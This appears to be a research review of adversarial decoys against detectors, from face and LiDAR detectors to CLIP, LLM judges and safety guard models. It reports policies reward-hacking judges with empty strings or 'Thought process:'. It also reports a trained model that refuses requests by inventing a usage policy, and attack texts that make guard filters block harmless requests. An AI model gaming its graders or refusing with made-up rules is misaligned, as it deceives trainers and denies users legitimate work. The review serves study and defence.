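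Their target was Viola-Jones, then the standard face detector, which compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles. It outputs only yes or no, so they had no score to raise. Blending a face with a picture of granite did not work, because the detector stopped firing once granite made up more than 16% of the blend, while people could still recognise the face until granite reached 58%.

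McCoyd and Wagner therefore started with a face that the detector accepted, changed random pixels one at a time to bring the picture closer to a harmless cover image, and undid any change that stopped the detector from firing. The finished pictures did not look like faces to the researchers. They triggered the detector as image files, but not when a tablet displayed them to a webcam.

To fix this, the researchers measured what the tablet and webcam did to an image. They displayed a plain grey picture and recorded 300 frames, which revealed a brighter centre and random noise. Pictures of thin bars showed how much the camera blurred the image, and other test images showed how it compressed the contrast between dark tones. They combined these effects and the enlargement of each pixel on the screen in a simulation. The simulation left out the curvature caused by the lens and the imperfect alignment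 between image and camera pixels.

The search kept a change only if the detector fired on all ten simulated shots. Weaker rules, such as four out of five, had failed because the search made thousands of attempts and some bad changes passed by luck. Once it had accepted a few of these, it could not recover.

With an all-white cover, the search produced what looked like abstract dot art. The detector found a face in 97% of real webcam shots of one such image and in 70% of shots of another from a later stage of the same run. With a granite cover, the attack failed because detection through the camera dropped to zero long before the face became unrecognisable. Many images also did much worse in front of the real camera than in simulation. The abstract mentions printed images, but the tests used a tablet in a box that reduced glare. McCoyd and Wagner tested no defence and did not try to make a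 system recognise a particular person.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) describes an attack on face recognition that uses an optical illusion in free space. The attack requires no access to the recognition model, its hardware or the person it targets. An earlier method, which projected light onto a person's face, required access to both the person and the model, and each attack had to be computed separately. The paper compares its illusion to phantom attacks on cars, in which a flat image is detected as a solid object.

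### Phantom obstacles for cameras

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, Tesla's Autopilot and the Mobileye 630. They had no access to either model and did not calculate any special patterns. The Tesla braked when they projected an ordinary picture of a pedestrian onto the road. It stopped in the middle of the road when a stop sign appeared for an eighth of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The Mobileye system gave notifications about road signs that were not there.

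These demonstrations on particular vehicles don't give an overall success rate, but they show that a decoy can change what a car does, which a high score from a laboratory network cannot show. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla's system reacted even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors found no obstacle because its makers preferred reacting to a false detection over missing a real obstacle. That policy is sensible for accidental errors, since missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking for nothing, but it leaves the car more exposed to anyone who deliberately projects images of pedestrians.

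They concluded that the original detectors had never learned to distinguish real objects from pictures of them, so they proposed GhostBusters, which combines four small networks that examine a detected object's reflected light, surface, depth and surroundings. Using only the camera, it detected 99.4% of its targets with no false positives.

Phantoms on digital billboards are fairly simple to counter, so *bAdvertisement* (2022) placed them in printed advertisements instead, such as those on the back of a bus. It found that leading object detectors labelled people in advertisements as pedestrians and recognised road signs regardless of their colour or context.

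More recently, in *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used a street-art technique to stretch a picture of a car so that it looks like a solid vehicle to an approaching car's camera but like a distorted road marking from most other angles. They tuned the picture on one detector and tested it on four others that the attack could not access. Averaged over distances of 3 to 9 metres, the success rate was 71% for Faster R-CNN, 54% for SSD, 52% for YOLOv5 and 27% for RetinaNet. The better-known figure of over 90% applies only to the best conditions. Rain and darkness weakened the attack but did not stop it.

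These experiments used a driving simulator and four older detector designs. The results support the view that phantoms transfer between detectors, but they are weaker evidence than the Tesla demonstrations of what would happen on a road today.

### Phantom obstacles for laser sensors

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that emits laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. A flat projection can't create a solid shape in that cloud, but an attacker at the roadside can fire carefully timed pulses that the sensor records as reflections. The attacker needs to know the sensor's scanning pattern, which is public, but doesn't need access to the detection model.

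Early attacks on lidar added about 140 false points to a sensor's output. A later laser attack, PLA-LiDAR, could add up to 4,200 and made two detectors report objects that weren't there in 51% to 98% of cases. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser and added more than 16,000 points to the output of one commercial sensor.

The figures for the laser attacks come from *ATLAS* (2026), in which Zhang, Panse and colleagues examined whether newer detectors do better. They took the points that real vehicles produced in recordings from Waymo's cars, inserted them into other recorded scenes, and removed any points that the sensor could not have picked up from its position. They ran nine detectors on the altered scenes and counted an attack as successful when a detector drew a box that closely matched the phantom vehicle.

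The detectors that did best on standard tests tended to be the most vulnerable to phantom vehicles, but they were better than weaker models at finding real vehicles whose points an attacker had removed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to a common training technique that copies objects from a database into other scenes to provide more examples. This presumably teaches a detector to report anything shaped like a car, whether or not it fits the scene, which helps it find half-hidden cars but also makes it report phantoms. The researchers simulated the attacks, so their results don't show how hard it is to aim a laser at moving traffic.

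One proposed defense checks whether the density of an object's points fits its distance, since a distant car reflects fewer pulses than a near one. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023) compared 1,000 real cars with 1,000 forged ones and trained a module on this relationship, which attackers could not easily imitate with the equipment of the time. The defense may not remain effective, because the phantoms in the 2026 study consist of real recorded points and keep the natural thinning with distance. If an attacker could reproduce them exactly, the module would find nothing unusual in their density.

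Manufacturers can also change the sensor. Newer LiDAR models vary the timing of their pulses and give each pulse a recognisable fingerprint, which makes convincing false reflections harder to produce. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes research in which these sensors had different weaknesses from older ones. An attacker could still hide real objects from the sensor without synchronising with it, so a defence against decoys may leave evasion possible.

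### One image for many captions

Researchers have generated synthetic fingerprints, called "master prints", that each match the real fingerprints of many people. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption describes an image, by generating images that score highly with many different captions. Image search engines can rank results by these scores, so one such image in the database could come first for many unrelated searches.

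CLIP converts an image and a caption into lists of numbers called embeddings and measures how closely they point in the same direction. A perfect match would score 1, but a photograph with its correct caption typically scores about 0.3. Image and caption embeddings lie in separate regions, separated by what researchers call a modality gap. Freiberger and colleagues reasoned that an image unlike any photograph might land inside the gap, closer to many captions than any real picture is. To find one, they repeatedly adjusted an image to raise its score with whichever caption in a chosen set matched it worst.

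Researchers aimed a single decoy image at 25 ImageNet classes and compared its CLIP scores with those of the real photographs in those classes. A decoy made from a random starting image, using CLIP's weights, outscored 99.92% of the photographs. A version that began with a real photograph and still looked like one outscored 99.76%. A decoy made using only CLIP's scores outscored 97.92%. In the 975 classes that the researchers had not targeted, the decoys still outscored between 74% and 89% of the photographs on average.

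The first fix was to shift the two sets of embeddings towards each other, which narrows the modality gap. The existing decoys then outscored only 1% to 3% of the photographs, but new decoys that the researchers made against the altered model outscored 39% to 63%. The lower figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, so the higher ones are a better guide for an operator facing a persistent attacker.

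The other fix was a separate classifier trained to detect visual traces of the search. It was 99.01% accurate on a test set in which half the images were decoys, and those decoys were made by the same method as its training examples. Decoys would be far rarer in a real database, so most of the images it removed there could be harmless. Cropping or covering part of a decoy also weakened it, because the information that raises the score is spread over the whole picture.

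In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced stronger master images. One started as a picture of sunflowers and had an average score of nearly 0.66 across ten captions for famous paintings, compared with about 0.54 for the best image from 2023. Converting these decoys to greyscale sharply reduced their scores, and a detector based on this drop was 91% accurate. The researchers argue that an attacker who avoided colour would lose much of the score, which is plausible because their method concentrates its changes in fine colour and texture.

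### What newer image models still accept

Newer image-and-text models still have the problem, as Freiberger and colleagues also made working master images for BLIP and SigLIP, two successors to CLIP. Some robots now use such encoders for vision, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studied household robots that visible writing alone can mislead. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, so a written word in a scene can raise the score for the thing it names and compete with the object's appearance, and SigLIP has the same weakness.

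Some of these errors occur without an attacker. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 cases in which CLIP confidently matched an image to the wrong class. The causes were words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names, writing in the picture, and objects that usually accompany the target. Larger versions of CLIP did consistently better, whereas general improvements to the LiDAR detectors made phantoms more effective. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) reports that models like CLIP often have trouble distinguishing real objects from look-alikes. It also identifies a direction in CLIP's embeddings that separates the two, and using this direction improved image search results. The embeddings therefore contained at least some of the information needed to tell them apart, but the ordinary score made little use of it.

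Unrecognisable images still trigger classifiers too. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered photographs that a network classified correctly, changing them by at least a set amount while keeping the network's score for the original class high. The networks, including a small vision transformer, kept the original label with nearly 100% confidence even when the alteration was as large as the picture's content.

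Five volunteers tried to classify images made for one of the networks. They were right 85% of the time on the small original photographs and 8% of the time, in only 12 judgements, on the most heavily altered ones, for which they mostly chose "cannot tell". The volunteers did about as badly when Borji added the same amount of random noise, so the search was not especially good at hiding the object from people, but it did keep the network certain while the object disappeared.

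The attack succeeded every time against an adversarially trained network. This does not necessarily conflict with Feather and colleagues' finding that such training made metamers easier for people to recognise, because the two studies measured different things. Borji counted an attack as successful if the network kept its label after a large change, whether or not people could still recognise the object in the image.

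Except on simple digits, the images usually failed on a different network. A second network gave the same label about 97% of the time on digits, but only 36% of the time on small colour photographs and 10% or less on ImageNet pictures. So an attacker who wants an unrecognisable decoy for a modern image model probably needs access to that model, or at least to its scores. A projected pedestrian doesn't require this access, because it looks like an ordinary pedestrian and any pedestrian detector has to respond to that appearance.

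## Decoys for language models that grade answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trying many outputs and rewarding those that score well, much as the evolutionary algorithm that fooled AlexNet favoured high-scoring images. It can therefore find worthless answers that a judge accepts.

### How a judge supplies the reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In the simplest arrangement with an LLM judge, each training step works like this:

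1. The policy writes several responses to a question.
2. The judge reads the question, a reference answer and one of the responses.
3. The judge outputs YES if the response's final answer matches the reference, and NO if it doesn't.
4. A YES earns a reward of 1 and a NO earns 0. The training procedure then adjusts the policy so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely.

The judge is a detector meant to identify responses whose final answer matches the reference. A decoy is a response that gets a YES without a matching answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines judges more broadly, to include models that compare two answers or rank a longer list. Checking one response against a reference should be one of the easier judging tasks, since the judge is given the right answer.

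An ordinary program can also compare answers, and it is much harder to fool with an empty answer, but it rejects too many correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three such programs on maths answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of a difference in form, such as "3 hours" instead of "180 minutes". When a language model rechecked the rejected answers during training, the average score of the model being trained rose from 55.0 to 57.3 on maths tests.

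### Ten strings that pass as answers

A collapsed training run led Zhao and colleagues to their decoys. The policy being trained had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the judge was a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. After the collapse, they gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:", and most of its other responses were promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of the responses as correct.

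To find out how common the flaw was, the researchers tested a range of judges with ten strings, which they called master keys. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five benchmarks. Two covered general knowledge and reasoning, and three covered maths: school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder school problems (MATH) and competition problems (AIME).

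The table gives each judge's average FPR across all these strings and benchmarks, and its highest FPR for any one string on any one benchmark. Every input was a decoy, so these rates measure how often decoys succeed, like the 80% assumed in the worked example of the phishing monitor, not the FPR on ordinary wrong answers. The last column shows accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test of how well judges grade ordinary responses.

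| Judge | Average FPR | Highest FPR | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
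| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models trained specifically to grade answers, and each used its own prompt. The general-purpose models shared a prompt that told them to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, but they still accepted the decoys.

Acceptance rates varied widely by string and by benchmark, which the averages don't show. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the competition problems but "Solution" on only 0.1% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet's average was 0.7% on one general benchmark and 28.2% on the competition problems, while GPT-4o's was higher on school arithmetic (21.5%) than on competition problems (3.6%). Someone who tested a judge with one string on one benchmark could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was safe.

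Accuracy on ordinary responses is an even poorer guide to how often a grader accepts decoys. Qwen2.5-72B and Multi-sub RM are almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted these decoys about 60 times as often. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a similar result within a single grading system. When its developers removed a rule-based check, accuracy on ordinary responses stayed about the same, but the false positive rate on responses with no final answer rose from 11.5% to 15.1%. Ordinary test sets contain too few such responses to affect average accuracy.

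All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) audited two models released in 2026, using 471 maths problems and a different set of decoys. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single punctuation symbol on 84.7% of the problems but almost never accepted any other decoy. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each decoy on at most 1.5% of them. Newer judges can evidently be much better, but a judge that rejects nearly every decoy may still accept one of them on most problems.

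### Model size, reasoning and the missing question

Larger judges were not consistently harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false positive rate (FPR), but its verdicts hardly matched people's, so it was useless as a judge. The FPR rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Agreement with GPT-4o was also high at 7 to 14 billion.

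The researchers suggest that the largest models tend to solve the question themselves. Such a judge would output YES because the reference matched its own solution, whatever the response contained. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on competition problems.

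This is good evidence that the question contributes to the error, but it doesn't show that self-solving is the whole explanation. Llama 3 70B accepted the decoys on 89.1% of the competition problems, most of which it presumably couldn't have solved. On one of the general benchmarks, removing the question only reduced Qwen2.5-72B's FPR from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges often need the question there, because two differently worded answers may be equivalent only in context.

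The prompt may also explain an apparent conflict between studies. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of decoy on the same Qwen2.5-72B and found an average success rate of 1.2%. They used different decoys, but they also seem to have left the question out of the prompt for judges they had not specially trained.

Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step before answering and took a majority vote over five attempts, with mixed results. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate (FPR) on one general benchmark from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised it on school arithmetic from 87.6% to 95.5%. Llama 3 8B improved on every benchmark, and its FPR on MATH halved. Qwen2.5-7B got much worse, and its FPR on school arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

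Voting can only help if the judge usually gets the question right. If a judge accepts a decoy on 20% of independent attempts, the chance that it accepts the decoy on at least three of five attempts is about 6%, but if it accepts on 80% of attempts, that chance is 94%. One model's attempts at the same question are far from independent, so the real effect is weaker in both directions. Voting should therefore have lowered Qwen2.5-7B's initial 12.8% if it had any effect, which suggests that the step-by-step prompt caused the increase.

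### Training a judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make judges more resistant to decoys. They took 20,000 questions from a set of 160,000 graded examples, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical one was a statement that solving the problem required finding the median, with no attempt to find it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original 160,000 examples, and trained two new judges, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, on the combined set.

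The average false positive rate on the ten strings was 0.1% for the smaller judge and 0.8% for the larger one, and no string exceeded 5.4% on any benchmark. None of the ten strings appeared in the added data. The smaller judge was 94.5% accurate on VerifyBench and agreed with people as closely as GPT-4o did, so the repair didn't make the judges reject everything.

The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same 160,000 examples without the truncated answers, already had an FPR of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for that model before this training. Adding the truncated answers mainly removed the remaining false positives, such as an FPR of about 11% for "Thought process:" on one general benchmark.

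Near-zero rates on ten strings are also weak evidence about other strings. The researchers found more decoys by searching 1.5 million short texts for ones that closely resemble the three English openers. They tried six of these on GPT-4o, and the average FPR ranged from 5.4% on competition problems to 26.3% on school arithmetic. The openers in the test and the truncated sentences in the training data both begin a solution without giving one, so the test was closer to the training data than the lack of overlap suggests.

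Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested the published 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM, on a large pool of short strings that a language model could plausibly write and that had fooled general-purpose judges. At least one of these strings fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, while the ten original strings together fooled it on practically none. Some increase was inevitable, because a larger pool has more chances to succeed. But the strings came from searches against other judges, and a search against Master-RM itself might find better ones. When the researchers attached the strings to complete but wrong solutions instead of submitting them alone, Master-RM accepted none of the solutions.

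Testing with a fixed list of decoys can make a grader seem harder to fool than it is, as happened with Omni-Judge. In Li and colleagues' version of the test, the ten original strings fooled it on less than 0.5% of the questions in any benchmark, but the new pool fooled it on 96% or more in each of the three maths benchmarks.

They also trained Omni-Judge to reject some of the new strings, and the choice of strings mattered more than the number. Training on ten examples spread across nine kinds of string cut its FPR on unfamiliar strings from about 30% to 4%, while training on the ten most effective strings raised it to 98%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but they fit the earlier MNIST results, where training on each batch of decoys protected a network against only some of the next ones.

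### Decoys that training discovers

In most of these tests so far, a person chose a string and submitted it. During training, the policy has to produce the decoy itself, and it may never trigger many of a judge's flaws. Li and colleagues trained a small policy on MATH problems ten times, with Qwen3-30B as the judge and no decoys supplied. In five of the ten runs, false acceptances came to dominate the rewards. Across these runs and ten more on school arithmetic, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty. After the researchers trained the judge to reject strings from their pool, none of the ten MATH runs collapsed.

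A judge's errors do much less damage if the policy can't trigger them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty grading and concluded that the type of error matters more than its frequency. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on a maths test, versus 75.9% with correct rewards. The reversals didn't depend on what the policy wrote, so the policy couldn't learn to trigger them. In another experiment, a grader wrongly rewarded responses that contained a particular keyword, and the policy's final accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

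Huang and colleagues trained a small judge to grade more accurately, and it did better than the original on a fixed set of responses. When they used it to train a policy, the rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's grades for the policy's responses fell. The policy had learned to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Training with the original judge caused no such collapse, although that judge also accepted many decoys in direct tests. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy had not been strong enough to exploit the original judge.

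### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues propose a way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit. A decoy earns a reward only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses that follow the pattern × judge's FPR on that pattern

Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards a pattern earns per step at the start of training. With 256 responses a step, a pattern the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards. A pattern the policy produces 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as more dangerous, but the first has higher exposure.

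The researchers tested the idea with 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The patterns ranged from single symbols to false claims that a grader had already approved the answer. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, almost never produced them naturally, and only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched one. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03.

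They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning, by training the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by decoys. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at each level. They then measured how often each version produced each pattern and how often each judge accepted it.

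The researchers did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, two sets of questions and the three versions of the policy. Nine more tested three further judges, and the last three were controls without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited if the share of test responses in which it fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next test.

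The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest FPR in six runs and was the one the policy produced most often in two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure, only on their product. The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent.

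The researchers also calculated an AUROC for the 24 runs with the first four judges. Here it is the chance that an exploited pattern had a higher score than an unexploited one:

| Score used for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| Judge's FPR alone | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary responses | 0.379 |

FPR alone predicts exploitation well partly because many comparisons are easy. A policy can't exploit a pattern that the judge never accepts, and one of the four judges accepted hardly any. Exposure matters more for predicting which of several accepted patterns will take over. The researchers assumed that less accurate judges would be more vulnerable, so an AUROC below 0.5 for accuracy means that exploitation was somewhat more common with the more accurate judges. That comparison is coarse because a judge's accuracy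 is the same for all 14 patterns.

Exposure may also resolve the puzzle that Huang and colleagues left open. Lyu and colleagues used the same two judges with the same versions of the policy. On the harder questions, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, so the policy's exposures were much higher with the more accurate judge.

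### The floor of 1.92

In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern that started with an exposure below 1.92. Of the two patterns in the calculation above, with exposures of 3.1 and 1.2, only the first is above that value.

Six additional runs tested pairs much like this one. The researchers planted only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the training examples, and chose the pairs so that the pattern with the higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. In one run, the policy produced a false claim of authority 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.33. The rival pattern had an FPR of 90% but an exposure of only 1.35. The policy exploited the first pattern from step 60, and the rival never became common. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

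The floor was observed in runs of a certain length, so treating it as a safety limit would be risky. In the main runs, the step at which exploitation began was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, which gives about step 90 for an exposure of 3.1 and about step 240 for 1.2. The second figure lies outside the range of the data, but it suggests that some patterns below the floor might be exploited in a longer run.

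Patterns below the floor can also take over later. In three of the six additional runs, the rival started with an exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 and had replaced the first pattern by step 300. The training method rewards a response for scoring above the average of its group. Once the first decoy fills most of each group, that average mostly reflects the decoy's own score, so another decoy that the judge accepts even more often can gain on it. FPR therefore matters more as training goes on, provided the policy still occasionally writes the other decoy.

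Blocking one decoy doesn't help for long, either. In four repeated runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected a single pattern, and the policy exploited another pattern every time. Exposure predicted which one in three of the four runs, while FPR alone predicted it in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

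### Why hard questions matter

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy questions, which it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

The likely reason lies in the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares the responses to each question with one another, and the weight of a response in the update, called its advantage, is

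advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard question and the judge accepts only one, a decoy. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the decoy's advantage is about 2.5. If the question is easy and the judge accepts seven of the eight responses, including the decoy, the decoy's advantage is about 0.35. In the actual runs, Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted decoy's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on a hard question as on an easy one.

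A decoy that the judge accepts less often than the policy's typical response has a negative advantage on average, so training makes it rarer. Including this in the score raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993. The two sets of questions also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Still, developers want to train on questions that a policy can't yet answer reliably, and a flawed judge seems to do the most harm on those questions.

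### How far the prediction reaches

The evidence for exposure comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, planted decoys made up about a quarter of the preparatory training examples, far more than a developer would likely include by accident. The six additional runs used a more realistic share. Exploitation began earlier in those runs than the formula predicted, but within the stated margin of error.

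Decoys sometimes occur naturally often enough that planting them is unnecessary. The policies studied by Zhao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues found their decoys without planting. However, nobody measured exposure before those runs, so it is uncertain how well exposure would have predicted which decoys the policies found.

An exposure audit also covers only the patterns on its list, and a policy may find one that nobody thought to include. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on open-ended requests, using judges that scored each response from 0 to 9 without a reference answer. They had trained these judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model that also checked the finished policies.

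When the judges scored without reasoning first, their scores for the policies rose while gpt-oss-120b's fell, which exposed the problem. When the judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b also rated the policies highly. One of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter model, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note calling the refusal appropriate. The judges' instructions already included a rule against responses designed to win undeserved scores. The 8-billion-parameter model also fooled GPT-4.1, the grader for a public benchmark, which preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

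## Decoys for safety filters and activation monitors

Decoys for LLM judges earn undeserved rewards, while decoys for safety filters can be used by an attacker to make a chatbot refuse its users' harmless requests.

### What happens when a filter fires

A guard model is usually a language model fine-tuned to classify text, and sometimes pictures. It receives the user's request with a list of forbidden categories and writes either "safe", or "unsafe" and the category. The probability it gives to the word "unsafe" can serve as its score. The software passes requests labeled "safe" to the main model unchanged, and blocks those labeled "unsafe" and sends the user a fixed refusal. Some services also check the main model's reply.

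An activation probe reads the numbers a model computes while processing a conversation, rather than the text itself. Each layer of the main model produces thousands of these numbers, called activations, for every token. A simple probe multiplies each activation from one layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This takes very little extra compute, because the main model has to produce the activations anyway. The phishing detector that adds up 100 weak clues uses the same arithmetic, so a probe can have the same weakness.

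Operators often use a probe as a first screen and send the inputs it flags to a slower, more resource-intensive check. A decoy that triggers the probe then wastes computing power or a reviewer's time, and the user may never notice. If the probe blocks requests directly, the user gets a refusal, just as with a guard model.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Guard models block some harmless requests even when nobody is attacking them. For example, a filter that has learned to detect violent words may fire when a programmer asks how to "kill" a process, which means to stop a running program. XSTest, a widely used test set, contains 250 harmless prompts of this kind. Arbiter, a guard model described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and fired on 4.8% of them. A newer guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails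 through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) skips the written reasoning and had a lower rate.

Other guards do much worse on other prompts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested three guards on three kinds of prompts, with 100 of each kind. One kind, alarming-looking prompts, came from the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse. These prompts count as decoys because selection is enough to make an input a decoy, although the people who selected them were not targeting these guards.

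| Guard model | Harmful prompts blocked | Alarming-looking harmless prompts blocked | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99% | 76% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% |

The researchers counted only the guards' own blocks, which they could recognise by the fixed refusal text, so refusals by the main model don't inflate these figures. They treat the alarming-looking prompts as a worst case, not a sample of real traffic. The samples are also small, so one block in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 5%.

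The choice of harmless prompts can even change which guard looks better. Many comparisons use the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

On the table's 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts, WildGuard scores 0.94 and Llama Guard 3 scores 0.89. When the alarming-looking prompts replace the ordinary ones, WildGuard drops to 0.72 and Llama Guard 3 to 0.85. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guard models and reported F1 scores on prompts of 86% for WildGuard and 73% for Llama Guard 3. Its harmless prompts came from ordinary conversations, so an operator whose users often ask about poisons or weapons for good reasons might find that Llama Guard 3 does better.

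A request can also trigger a filter just by being unusual. Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, altered harmless questions about pictures by adding instruction-style openings, making them longer, or making them require several steps of reasoning. Six detectors of image-and-text jailbreaks caught between 87% and 99.5% of real attacks, but they also flagged 20% to 40% of the altered questions. The lowest false-alarm rate, 20%, came from the researchers' own detector, which had an AUROC of 0.97 in their main tests.

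Detectors that read activations can raise few false alarms on ordinary requests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that HERALD, a detector that follows a prompt's representation through a model's layers, fired on fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average. It never fired on coding tasks or school arithmetic, but did on 3% to 6% of a set of general instructions. The prompts were not chosen to look alarming, so these rates are comparable only with the last column of the table.

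### Blocking someone else's requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao studied what happens when an attacker causes such errors on purpose, usually by adding a short text to the template that the victim's app attaches to every request. The attacker could change the template through a software flaw that allows outsiders to write files, or persuade the victim to download a doctored version. The researchers considered four kinds of attacker:

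- one who can change the template and has the filter's weights;
- one who can change the template but can only send the filter requests and observe the results;
- one who can contaminate the data used to fine-tune the model that does the filtering, but can't touch the victim's app;
- one who can do both, and trains the model to refuse whenever an innocent-looking phrase appears.

For the first two, an automatic search starts with an openly harmful text. This triggers the filter, but anyone who opened the template would notice it. The search replaces and deletes pieces of the text, keeping versions that still make the filter reject a varied set of harmless requests. It prefers short versions whose meaning is far from the original. The finished texts are usually a few dozen characters long and mean little or nothing to a person.

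The researchers tested them on general questions, programming, maths, logic and reading comprehension. The table shows the share of harmless requests blocked when the attacker had the weights. Vicuna is a chat model that refuses requests itself, and the other three are separate guard models.

| Filter | Extra text in a fixed place | Extra text in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 54% |
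| Llama Guard 2 | 97% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99% | 84% |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | 94% |

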